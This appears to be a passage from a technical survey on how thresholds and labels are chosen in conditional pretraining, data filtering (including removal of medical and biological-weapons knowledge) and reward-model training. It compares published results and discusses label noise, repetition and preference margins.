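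Fan and colleagues also found that detailed labels for a document's domain helped more than coarse ones when placed before the text. The largest speedup came from detailed domain labels at the end of the document, where the model had to predict them. The team says it still has no clear explanation for why such information helps. One possibility is that a precise score carries some information about a page's style or subject, which would make the text easier to predict even if the score measured quality poorly.

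An extra token at the start of a document might also help even if the token carries no information. *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, which tests quality scores along with web addresses and topics, controls for this by giving one model only empty marker tokens before each text. Any advantage over that model must come from the information in the label.

### Asking for more than the data contains

A model that takes a score as input also needs one at generation, and users may want to request a very high one. Suppose the best training example scored 0.95 and a user asks for 1.2. The formula for conditional probability then divides zero by zero, so the data does not determine what the model should produce. If each score has its own token, the token for 1.2 either doesn't exist or never appeared in training. If the score is written in digits, the model has seen those digits in other combinations and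 will produce something, but no example shows what this combination means. If the number goes straight into the network, the network extrapolates from the relationship it learned, which may improve the output, leave it unchanged or ruin it. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* describes practitioners who request returns above the theoretical maximum and so rely on this extrapolation working.

Problems can begin within the range of the data, because the highest scores are rare and often partly due to error. Suppose quality and scoring error both follow bell curves with the same spread, and a score is the sum of the two. When a text scores 3 points above average, quality then accounts for only 1.5 of those points on average, and error for the rest. A model asked for such scores learns the features that raise the score by error as well as those that make text good. A high score may also be common in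 the whole dataset but absent for a particular prompt.

Using two labels prevents requests for impossible scores, but strong guidance brings back much of the same risk because it pushes the model beyond the distribution it learned for the good token.

Quark improves the data instead of raising the request. The user always asks for the best group, and the method keeps adding new continuations generated after that group's token, so the best fifth of the pool gets better. Toxicity fell in every group during training. When Lu and colleagues generated the new text after randomly chosen tokens instead, the average worst-case toxicity was 0.286, compared with 0.194 with the best group's token. Quark must generate and score new text in each round. With a fixed corpus, a developer can at least limit requests to scores that many training examples reached, such as the 90th percentile.

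### When each choice is supported

Two labels suit a task with one boundary that matters, such as whether a text contains an email address. They also suit a scorer that can separate bad text from acceptable text but can't reliably rank the acceptable text, as is usual with toxicity. Two labels have the most practical support in robotics, although the evidence comes from comparisons with weighting or with finer labels for poor data, not with a good continuous label.

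Using several labels is easier to justify when the scorer reliably ranks examples that fall above the boundary and each group has enough examples. Counts of style violations in code come closer to meeting these conditions than toxicity scores do. The main benefit is being able to choose the strictness after training. There is only weak evidence that more groups produce better output at the same strictness.

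The evidence for raw scores is strongest in reinforcement learning with an exact reward, when improvement beyond any single threshold is valuable and the method gives enough weight to rare successes. Fine-grained scores may also help as background information in pretraining. The evidence favours coarser labels for steering what a language model writes, since Prabhumoye and colleagues' exact toxicity scores worked much worse than two fixed values. A reward model can keep the detail more easily by training on soft labels, because nobody has to choose a score to request.

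## Thresholds in data filtering

Researchers have varied the threshold much more often in filtering than in conditional training. The filtering results are also relevant to conditional training, because the two methods have the same ideal target at the same threshold. For example, if the top 10% of a corpus contains too little chemistry to learn from, so does the text marked by a "good" token that covers the same 10%.

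In practice, a strict cut should reduce a conditional model's general ability less than a filtered model's, because the conditional model still learns from the other 90% of the data, which is labelled instead of deleted. In principle, the cut narrows the output of both models equally.

A conditional model still learns from text labelled as bad, which is a drawback when that text contains dangerous knowledge. If the training data includes instructions for culturing a pathogen, marked with the bad token, the model learns them, and anyone who can supply that token can ask for them. A developer who wants the model to lack this knowledge has to keep the text out of training.

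A filter's *recall* is the share of unwanted text that it removes, and its *precision* is the share of the removed text that is unwanted. In the earlier invented corpus of 10,000 sentences, the lenient toxicity cut had 90% recall and 27% precision, while the strict cut had 99% recall and 6% precision.

### Removing medicine from a model

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) is the most detailed study of thresholds in data filtering. Rathi and Radford were interested in dangerous knowledge, but their models, which had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities even without a filter. They therefore removed medical knowledge instead and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related subject. They trained the models on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages that scored at least 3 for educational value.

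Rathi and Radford's scorer rates single tokens. To make training examples for it, they ran text through a sparse autoencoder built for Gemma 2, an open Google model, and picked out 600 components that respond to medical content. A token counted as medical if at least two of these components were four standard deviations or more above their average activity. Neighbouring tokens also counted if any of the components was active, so that the label could cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter", not only the last word. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to score the corpus. This is another case of binarizing twice. They chose the first threshold, four standard deviations, mostly by inspecting the results.

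The scores were used in two ways. *Loss masking* keeps a medical token in the context but does not train the model to predict it. *Removal* replaces the token with a placeholder, so the token never appears in the model's input.

In the main sweep, Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters, using thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They compared the token scorer with one that judged whole documents. They used loss on medical papers to measure how much medicine each model had missed, and loss on biology papers to measure the side effects. At the same loss on medical papers, models trained with the token filter had lower loss on biology papers.

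Whole documents are a poor unit for filtering because medical text is scattered. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents. About half of the tokens deleted with them were not medical, and many of the remaining documents still contained medical passages. Korbak and colleagues' finding that sentence labels worked better than document labels is consistent with this.

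Filters for text quality also seem to work better on smaller units of text. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for cleaning web pages. With rules that deleted whole documents, the researchers kept 23.4 billion tokens from one batch of pages, and a model trained on the result averaged 44.2% on nine tests. When they replaced one of those rules with several that delete single lines, they kept 27.2 billion tokens and the average rose to 45.5%. They added other checks at the same time, so the smaller unit may not account for the whole gain.

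Rathi and Radford's filter had a larger effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, which is borderline for this filter, but not in other sciences or the humanities.

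The knowledge was also hard to put back. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers until the models caught up with the unfiltered one. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much medical text as one that had learned medicine and then gone through an "unlearning" procedure. Starting the filter early mattered, as it did with Korbak and colleagues' labels. When Rathi and Radford turned on the filter 40% of the way through training, it was about ten times less effective.

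### Random labelling errors

To see how much accuracy matters, Rathi and Radford took the labels from their best token classifier and flipped some at random, from medical to non-medical and the reverse. The classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. If a is its accuracy and r is the share of labels flipped, the new error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

With a = 0.89, flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to 15%, and flipping 10% raises it to 19%. The first few points of extra error made the filter much less effective, but further errors did less and less harm.

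A simple calculation suggests that labeling errors matter most when a filter would otherwise remove nearly all of its target. Suppose a filter removes medical text from a corpus of 10 billion tokens, one-tenth of which are medical, and the labels are perfect. Flipping 1% of the labels lets 10 million medical tokens through, and a model that would otherwise have seen none can learn basic medicine from them. If 500 million medical tokens were already getting through, another 10 million would teach the model very little. The flips also remove 90 million non-medical tokens, but almost 9 billion remain.

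This steep early loss probably matters less when the aim is to steer a model's style. In the same example, medical tokens would make up only about 0.1% of the text after the good token, and an ideal conditional model would generate them at that rate. That is a small failure if a developer wants fewer insults, but it can be a large one if the goal is for the model never to have learned something.

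Random flips let through a little of every medical topic. A real scorer might remove almost all cardiology text but miss most dentistry text, because it has learned to recognize only cardiology. The experiment doesn't show which kind of error would do more harm at the same overall error rate.

In a separate test, Rathi and Radford compared several classifiers, setting each one's threshold to remove 20% of tokens. The classifiers' F1 scores on web pages ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the more accurate ones made better filters. Because every filter removed the same share, the difference must come from how well each classifier ranked the tokens, so a developer can't get the same improvement by moving a less accurate classifier's threshold.

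### Strict cuts and imperfect scorers

Moving the threshold can compensate for some of a scorer's mistakes. Rathi and Radford argue that a developer with a poor scorer should set a strict threshold, accepting low precision for high recall. The filter then removes nearly all of the medical text and much of the harmless text. A large enough model can still learn most of what it needs from the remaining harmless text, but there is too little medical text left for it to learn medicine.

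They tested the idea by training models of up to 521 million parameters with loss masking at a range of thresholds. As the models grew, stricter thresholds came closer to the ideal combination of poor prediction on medical text and good prediction on other text. But stricter thresholds also made the models worse at predicting other text, and the strictest had the largest effect.

The evidence for using this remedy with a weak scorer is indirect, because the sweep used the best classifier. As the scorer's ranking gets weaker, a developer also has to delete more harmless text for each medical token removed. If the scorer ranked tokens at random, any threshold would remove the same share of the medical text as of the whole corpus.

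In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) chose strict thresholds for a more realistic purpose, which was to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens. Their first scorer counts how many terms from a list written by a language model appear in a document, and flags any document with two or more. Their second scorer is a classifier that estimates the probability that a flagged document contains the unwanted knowledge.

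The team tried two filters:

| | Main training (500 billion tokens) | Final phase (50 billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | Word list alone: 8.4% of documents removed | Word list alone: 9.4% removed |
| Weak filter | Word list alone: 8.4% removed | Word list, then classifier: 5.0% removed |

In the final phase, the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the word list had flagged. The strong filter removed those too, because the team would rather lose harmless biology than let unwanted biology through. But the two filters were identical for the first 500 billion tokens, so comparing them provides little evidence about how strict filtering should be during most of training.

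O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training. They could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt. A strict threshold was practical here because the subject is rare. If documents are equally long, deleting 8.4% of them means training on the remainder about 1.09 times to use the same training budget. A filter with equally low precision would remove much more of the data if the subject appeared in half the web's documents.

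Anthropic researchers have also filtered documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). Rathi and Radford describe this work as further evidence that a good document classifier can robustly suppress such knowledge. Rathi and Radford's own results suggest that scoring individual tokens rather than whole documents would preserve more of the related science.

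### Why toxicity is a different problem

Earlier studies of filtering, including *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) and *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), mostly dealt with toxicity. Longpre and colleagues found that removing toxic text made models worse at recognizing it and harder to train to refuse toxic requests correctly. The 4chan experiment of Li and colleagues also suggested that removing toxic text can have drawbacks, as did *Safety Pretraining*, in which the strictest filter produced a model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

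Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more of the ordinary ones. The model trained with the document filter refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

They attribute the contrast to what the model has to distinguish. A model that has never trained on medical tokens can learn to refuse whenever the words are unfamiliar. Toxic sentences are mostly made of familiar words, so the model needs examples to learn which combinations are abusive. In a further test that supports this explanation, the small models trained with token filtering distinguished medical text from other text about as well as the unfiltered model did, but were much worse at distinguishing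 neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models seem to have detected that medical text was unfamiliar without having learned much about its content.

Deletion therefore suits knowledge that the model should refuse to discuss at all. The case for labels is stronger with toxicity, because a model has to recognize abuse to respond to it well, and conditional training keeps examples of abuse in the training data.

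### How much noise to expect in a quality sweep

Quality filters are meant to improve the model in general, and the differences between cuts are often smaller than one percentage point, so they could come from chance. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained models of one billion parameters on about 103 billion tokens of filtered web text in four languages. They repeated some runs after retraining the quality classifier on a different random sample of examples, which provides a useful check on this.

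In the repeated runs, retraining the classifier while keeping the same share of the data changed the average test score by 0.8 points in French, 0.8 in Spanish, 0.3 in Arabic and 0.1 in Chinese. In French, changing only the random seed for training the language model changed the average by 0.3 points. The typical change from retraining the classifier was about 0.6 points. By that rough standard, the average scores from two cuts should differ by more than a point before a developer expects the better cut to score higher again with a new classifier. If the classifier stays the same, a smaller difference may be enough.

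Turki and colleagues compared keeping the top 10% and the top 15% of the data, using a classifier trained on many languages:

| Language | Keep 10% | Keep 15% | Difference | Change from retraining a single-language classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40.64% | 42.09% | +1.45 | 0.76 |
| Spanish | 38.55% | 38.97% | +0.42 | 0.83 |
| Chinese | 42.36% | 42.11% | −0.25 | 0.12 |

Only the French difference is large enough to take seriously, but three-quarters of that gain came from two of the eight tests, one of which has only 83 questions in French. The Spanish and Chinese differences are small and in opposite directions. The team concludes that developers should tune the share separately for each language. This is sensible advice, but these runs don't show that the best share differs between Spanish and Chinese.

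The team got similar gains by improving the classifier instead. A quality classifier usually learns to separate good examples from random web pages, most of which are easy to reject. Turki and colleagues took their bad examples from pages that an earlier classifier had ranked between the 50th and 75th percentiles, which were fluent but not very informative. When they used the French classifier and still kept 10%, the average rose from 40.9% to 41.7%. That gain is about as large as the change from retraining the classifier, so it also needs more runs to confirm.

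### Two sweeps with small differences

Gowtham and colleagues tested different thresholds in the last stage of their pipeline, which uses two classifiers. One comes from DCLM, an earlier project on web data, and scores how closely text resembles instructions and clear explanations. The other scores how closely text resembles the questions in nine standard tests. The pipeline keeps a page if either score meets its threshold. The team trained a 530-million-parameter model for each of five threshold pairs, on 10.6 billion tokens from a pool of 100 billion.

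| DCLM threshold | Test-similarity threshold | Share kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2000 | 0.6350 | 26.4% | 50.28% |
| 0.0251 | 0.7600 | 26.9% | 50.65% |
| 0.0900 | 0.6350 | 29.3% | 50.22% |
| 0.0181 | 0.7347 | 31.1% | 50.25% |
| 0.0181 | 0.7000 | 33.3% | 50.12% |

The pair that kept 26.9% did best, beating the pairs that kept 31.1% and 33.3% by 0.40 and 0.53 points. The share kept can't explain much of this, because the first pair kept almost exactly the same share as the best pair but scored 0.37 points lower. The other pairs' scores span only 0.16 points, although their shares vary by seven percentage points.

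Which pages the filter kept may matter more than how many. The winning pair of thresholds was loose on the DCLM classifier score and strict on similarity to the tests, while the first pair was the reverse. But the team does not report repeated runs for the sweep, and 0.4 points is close to the change that Turki and colleagues got by changing only the training seed. The finished pipeline scores 48.2% elsewhere in the paper at the same model size and training length, 2.4 points below its score in the sweep, so something other than the thresholds evidently changed the average much more than the thresholds did.

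The sweep also shows that a threshold's nominal value can mean very little. A page with a DCLM score of only 0.0251, on a scale from 0 to 1, passed as good. The number works as a rank, like Korbak and colleagues' toxicity cutoff of 0.00056.

The second sweep also concerned medicine, but here the filter selected medical text instead of removing it. In *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training*, Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2025) tried to strengthen the medical knowledge of a seven-billion-parameter model late in its training. One-tenth of the new training text came from pages that a classifier had rated highly for medical value, and the rest was the usual mixture. The classifier learned from a language model's ratings on a five-point scale, much like FineWeb-Edu's.

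The team tried thresholds from 2 to 5 in steps of 0.5 and found that 2.5 worked best. Using only the highest-scoring documents was worse than adding no medical pages and continuing with the usual mixture. The paper gives no scores for the sweep, and the team trained with filtered data only once per setting, so readers can't judge whether 2.5 was reliably better than nearby thresholds.

Ostapenko and colleagues suspect that the top documents were too alike. They were also easier for the model to predict before the extra training, which suggests it had less to learn from them. The starting corpus may matter too. The pages came from FineWeb-Edu, where an earlier filter had already removed most low-quality pages, so a very strict second filter might mainly reduce variety.

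A cut of 2.5 on unrounded scores corresponds to FineWeb-Edu's cut of 3 on rounded scores. The two cuts are less comparable than they look, because the classifiers measure different things. In FineWeb-Edu, a cut of 2.5 kept 28% of pages when the team scored them for medicine, but only 10% when it scored them for mathematics. The team chose the cut by testing medical data, then used it for mathematics. Using the same cut for a third subject would keep a different share of pages.

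### What a stricter quality cut selects

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, help explain why data at the very top of a quality ranking can be less useful than expected. They studied classifiers trained to distinguish a small, trusted reference set, such as a collection of well-written answers, from an ordinary web crawl. The developer then keeps the share of the crawl that the classifier rates as most similar to the reference set.

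An ideal classifier of this kind gives a document x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref and p_web are the document's probabilities in the reference set and the crawl. The score rises with the ratio of the two. A document can therefore score highly because it is common in the reference set or because it is rare on the web. Suppose news summaries make up 10% of the reference set and 5% of the crawl, while logic puzzles make up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the crawl. The ratio is 2 for the summaries and 10 for the puzzles. A strict cut keeps the puzzles and drops the summaries, even though summaries are ten times as common in the reference set.

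In the team's experiments, models of 350 million parameters generally did better on a test of school science when trained on smaller shares of the crawl. With a reference set of mathematical web pages, however, accuracy fell again once the share became very small. For most reference sets, the models first got better at predicting the reference text as the share shrank, then got worse. For two of the sets, models trained on the smallest shares predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

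The team divided one reference set into tenths by score. Stricter cuts kept improving the model's predictions for the top tenth but made them much worse for the bottom tenth. The filter had moved the model towards the part of the reference set that is least like the web. That part happened to resemble the science test, so the test scores went up.

Nait Saada and colleagues also trained models on separate bands of the ranking. A model trained on documents from the middle of the ranking predicted the top 5% better than one trained on the top 5% itself. They suggest that the middle bands may be more diverse. Their main conclusion is that quality filtering works by removing bad text rather than by finding a small amount of excellent text. This fits the poor result that Ostapenko and colleagues got with top-scoring documents.

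In another experiment, the team used the classifier to keep 20% of the crawl and used the result as a new, very large reference set. A model trained directly on that set reached 50.1% accuracy. When they trained a second classifier on the set and kept the top 1%, accuracy rose to 53.8%. This 3.7-point gap is much larger than those in the other sweeps. A strict cut on a raw crawl can therefore help a lot, although the classifier changed as well as the share kept.

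The ranking can also reflect accidental features of the reference set. Documents in one reference set were shorter than ordinary web pages, so the classifier learned to give short pages high scores, and each stricter threshold left shorter documents in the training data. A good token based on that threshold would train the model to produce short text as well as good text, and no threshold would separate the two.

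### More computing power and limited data

A filtering threshold that suits a small experiment may not suit a large training run. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) concluded that the best strictness changes with model size and the amount of training. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models of several sizes for different lengths of time and could not confirm this. They titled their analysis "Optimal thresholds vary with compute", but report no clear trend after accounting for noise.

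Nait Saada and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Mizrahi and colleagues extrapolating beyond the models they had trained. The scoring methods also differed, since Mizrahi's team ranked documents by similarity to the tests themselves, while Nait Saada's team used separate reference sets. The evidence is too noisy to support a rule in either direction.

Nait Saada and colleagues also left out the effect of repeating text, which might change the best share to keep. To study quality alone, they always kept enough text to train each model without repetition. This was possible because their crawl held 32 trillion tokens, and 1% of that is 320 billion. Most languages and specialized subjects have far less text.

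In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025) scored Romanian web pages on FineWeb-Edu's educational scale and counted what remained at each threshold. The last column shows how many passes over the remaining text a training run of 100 billion tokens would require.

| Cut | Tokens kept | Documents kept | Average tokens per document | Passes for 100 billion tokens |
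|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 31.6 billion | 18.7 million | 1,690 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 | 22.6 billion | 12.0 million | 1,880 | 4.4 |
| 3.0 | 15.2 billion | 7.3 million | 2,090 | 6.6 |
| 3.5 | 9.2 billion | 3.9 million | 2,350 | 10.9 |
| 4.0 | 2.7 billion | 1.0 million | 2,660 | 37.6 |

Raising FineWeb-Edu's threshold from the usual 3 to 4 removes five-sixths of the text that passes at 3. The remaining documents also tend to be longer, whereas Nait Saada and colleagues found filtering that accidentally favored short pages. Negoiță and colleagues chose 3.5, partly because their computing budget was small and partly to match the size of a corpus made with another filter. They truncated each document at 4,096 tokens, which left 6.4 billion tokens. They used this text to continue training the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, so the model did not have to learn everything from such a small corpus. It did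 better on three Romanian tests than the same model trained further on unfiltered text. They trained only one model on filtered text, at one threshold, so the result supports filtering but can't show whether 3.0 or 4.0 would have been better.

Turki and colleagues tested strict filtering with repetition on Arabic text. They trained every model on the same number of tokens, so stricter filters meant more passes over the remaining text. The table gives average test scores for two classifiers.

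| Share kept | Passes over the text | Arabic-only classifier | Multilingual classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | At most 2 | 37.08% | 37.58% |
| 20% | 5 | 36.52% | 37.10% |
| 10% | 10 | 36.64% | 37.00% |

A model trained on unfiltered text scored 37.11%. All four strict filters scored 0.4 to 0.6 points lower than the lenient filter with the same classifier, and none beat the unfiltered text. Each difference between strict and lenient is only about twice the change from retraining the Arabic classifier. The four comparisons agree in direction, but they share two lenient runs, so one lucky run could have affected two of them. The results show no sign that ten passes were worse than five. At most, they support the conclusion that a strict cut gave no benefit once it forced this much repetition.

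The design can't distinguish harm caused by repetition from any harm caused by the strict cut itself. Ostapenko and colleagues cite Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), who found that filtered data quickly loses its value as a model trains on it repeatedly. Beyond some point, fresh text of lower quality is more useful. The best cut therefore depends on the length of the training run, even if the ranking of the documents stays the same. With the Romanian corpus, a run of 15 billion tokens could use a cut of 3.0 without repeating any text. A run of 30 billion tokens would have to lower the cut to about 2.0 or use the same pages twice.

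Two passes over the data may well be harmless, and Korbak and colleagues' toxicity filter gave competitive results with four. A conditional model avoids the choice because it can attach the good token to the 2.7 billion Romanian tokens above a cut of 4 and still learn the language from the rest. None of these studies trained a conditional model alongside its filtered ones, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

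## Thresholds in reward-model training

In reward-model training, developers apply thresholds to judgements about text, so the thresholds affect the language model only indirectly. With filters and control tokens, they apply thresholds to text that the language model reads. The judgements are usually graded at first, such as the share of raters who preferred an answer, a rating from 1 to 5, or the share of attempts that succeeded. Developers often turn them into yes-or-no labels before training.

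### What a majority vote discards

Most reward models learn from pairs. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and the reward model gives each answer a score. The *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts the gap between the scores, d = r(A) − r(B), into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

For a training target q, the loss is

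−q · log σ(d) − (1 − q) · log σ(−d)

With a soft label, q is the share of raters who preferred A, and the loss is lowest when the gap d equals ln(q/(1 − q)). If 6 of 10 raters prefer A, the best gap is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, and if 9 of 10 do, it is ln 9 ≈ 2.20. A majority vote applies a threshold of one half, which sets q = 1 for both pairs. The loss becomes −log σ(d), which always falls as d grows, so training keeps increasing both gaps. Once the first pair's gap reaches 2.20, the soft label would push it down three times as hard as the hard label pushes it up.

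A real reward model can't widen every score gap separately, because it scores similar answers similarly and some similar pairs have opposite majorities. In a large group of pairs that the model treats alike, each rater might have a 60% chance of preferring the A-type answer. If panels of ten vote and the developer drops the ties, A wins 79% of the remaining panel votes, and the score gap settles at 1.34 instead of 0.41. If each rater has a 90% chance of preferring A, the gap settles at about 8.8 instead of 2.20.

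The exaggeration comes from taking the majority vote, not from asking yes-or-no questions. If a developer keeps all ten votes as separate comparisons, the loss is ten times the soft-label loss and has the same optimum. Even one randomly chosen vote per pair gives the same optimum, given enough data. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that this holds for any answer scale on which the raters' answers average out to the true share. Single votes are noisier, so a model needs more of them.

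The same paper uses simulated raters to measure how much that noise reduces reward-model accuracy. A 27-billion-parameter reward model gave each pair a preference probability, and the team randomly sampled coarser labels from it, keeping the average the same. The table gives the accuracy of two small reward models on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score.

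| Training labels | Llama 3.2, 1B parameters | Gemma 2, 2B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single yes-or-no votes | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels, including a tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a tie option recovered most of the loss. On held-out pairs from the training collection, results for the four kinds of label differed by about half a point or less, so the finer labels mainly helped with unfamiliar data. The yes-or-no labels were random draws, so the experiment doesn't test a majority vote.

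### Keeping the strength of a preference

The share of raters who prefer an answer doesn't measure how strongly they prefer it, since ten out of ten raters might find it only slightly better. Many datasets therefore also ask each rater how much better the chosen answer is, and someone has to decide how a rating such as "slightly better" should affect the loss. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer, which would make the rating usable as a soft label. Most developers instead choose their own number for each rating.

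Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) subtracted a *margin* m from the gap d between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, giving the loss −log σ(d − m). The larger of its two sets of margins ran from 3 for the strongest preference to 0 for the weakest. The margin made the reward model more accurate on clearly separated pairs, but it also pushed the scores towards two extremes. The formula would suggest this result, since it requires wider gaps for strong preferences and sets no upper limit for weak ones. Meta dropped the margin a year later because the improvements diminished once the team had more data, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

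*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared the margin loss with a *scaled* loss, which multiplies each pair's ordinary loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, much like showing the model the strongest preferences three times. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 6,766 pairs with each loss. On RewardBench, the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. When they started from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings, the ordinary loss scored 92.7, the margin loss 93.0 and the scaled loss 93.7. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so each score has a sampling error of at least half a point, but the scaled loss came first both times. The model trained only to predict ratings scored 93.0, which suggests that recording the strength of preferences matters more than recording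 it in pairs.

Developers still disagree about which values to use. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses equally spaced margins by default, while *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes weights of 1, 3 and 10.

The most thorough recent comparison, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), trains the thresholds together with the reward model. It places six of them along the scale of reward gaps, one between each pair of neighbouring labels from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". If the boundaries of "slightly better" were at 0.5 and 1.5, a response pair with that label would have its lowest loss at a gap of 1, and the loss would rise again if the gap grew to 4. Every label except the two extremes therefore has a finite target gap, which neither a margin nor a scaled loss provides.

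The team tested six losses on two datasets, three base models and two benchmarks. Averaging the twelve published totals for each loss gives this ranking:

| Loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned thresholds, symmetric around zero | 71.1% |
| Scaled | 69.4% |
| Margin | 69.1% |
| Learned thresholds, separate penalty for each | 68.0% |
| Learned thresholds, not symmetric | 67.6% |
| Soft labels with hand-set probabilities | 66.8% |

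The symmetric version had the best total in seven of the twelve comparisons. The other two versions with learned thresholds did worse than the margin and the scaled loss, so learning the thresholds isn't enough by itself. Soft labels came last, but their probabilities were guesses assigned to words such as "better" rather than calculated from counts of raters.

In one setting, Afsharrad and colleagues also compared the symmetric version with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. With the symmetric version, the number of misranked RewardBench pairs fell from 433 to 282, and the average score gap on misranked pairs fell from 3.8 to 0.5. The drop in the gap is hard to interpret because the symmetric version penalizes large thresholds, which keeps all its scores on a smaller scale and may account for part of the drop.

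Preference strength is also expensive to collect, and raters may not use the rating levels consistently. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) collects only judgments of which of two preferences is stronger, then uses the reward gap of the weaker pair as the margin for the stronger pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) infers strength from implicit signals instead of asking raters for it.

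### Minimum gaps and lost ties

Developers often keep only pairs whose answers are far enough apart. Wang and colleagues excluded the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero and another 10% on which raters disagreed widely. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes removing pairs with similar responses. According to Liu and colleagues, Llama 3's developers merged the top two of four preference levels and discarded the rest.

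Discarding nearly tied pairs makes sense with hard labels. If 55% of people prefer A, a single vote picks B 45% of the time, and the loss gives an equally strong push toward whichever answer won. A soft label makes the same pair useful because it keeps the gap between the two rewards close to zero.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of ties by training reward models on 32,768 pairs and varying the share that were ties. Without ties, the Gemma model ranked 93.6% of held-out pairs correctly, but its loss measured against the simulated raters was 6.5 nats per pair, far worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving every pair a probability of 50%. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, the loss fell to 0.60 and the ranking accuracy rose to 94.7%. The Llama model's loss fell from 1.04 to 0.33. Ties had a small and irregular effect on RewardBench, which checks only the ranking.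 A developer who only wants to pick the best of several answers could therefore do without ties, but training methods that use the size of the gap between two answers' scores need them more.

Requiring a minimum gap between separate ratings of two answers can also discard real preferences. In the HelpSteer2 data, raters showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness rating. A rule requiring a gap of at least one point would remove all of these pairs.

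Removing dissenting votes can hide disagreement between raters. Three to five people rated each HelpSteer2 pair, and the team kept the three most similar ratings. Ratings of 2, 2, 2, −1 and −2 would give the same label as five ratings of 2. This step and the removal of pairs with widely spread ratings raised agreement between raters (Cohen's kappa) from 0.49 to 0.84, and dropping the near-ties raised it to 0.88. Discarding disagreement is bound to raise kappa, so the increase doesn't mean that people would agree more about new answers.

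### Ratings of single answers

Many products collect a thumbs-up or a star rating for one answer at a time. KTO, named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, trains a language model directly on such feedback. It builds on *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the language model itself rather than to a separate reward model. DPO defines an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of the factor by which the answer's probability has changed since training began.

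Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, divide answers into desirable and undesirable. Let r be the logarithm of the change in an answer's probability and z a reference point, the model's estimated overall divergence from where it started. Training then maximizes

λ_D · σ(β(r − z)) for desirable answers

λ_U · σ(β(z − r)) for undesirable answers

where the two λ values weight the classes. For graded ratings, the paper suggests calling answers above some threshold desirable and those below it undesirable, with more weight on the extreme ratings.

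Moving this threshold has a harsher effect in KTO than in conditional training or filtering, because KTO lowers the probability of every answer on the undesirable side. Suppose that of 1,000 answers, 100 are rated 1, 200 are rated 2, 300 are rated 3, 250 are rated 4 and 150 are rated 5.

| Lowest desirable rating | Desirable | Undesirable | Suggested λ_D if λ_U = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 700 | 300 | 0.4–0.6 |
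| 4 | 400 | 600 | 1.5–2.3 |
| 5 | 150 | 850 | 5.7–8.5 |

The last column follows the paper's advice to give the desirable class 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable class. Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 makes 300 average answers examples to avoid rather than imitate, and at 5 the model also learns to avoid answers rated 4. Reweighting balances the two classes, but the model still learns to avoid these answers. The effect resembles that of Korbak and colleagues' unlikelihood training. Giving little weight to ratings near the threshold would reduce it.

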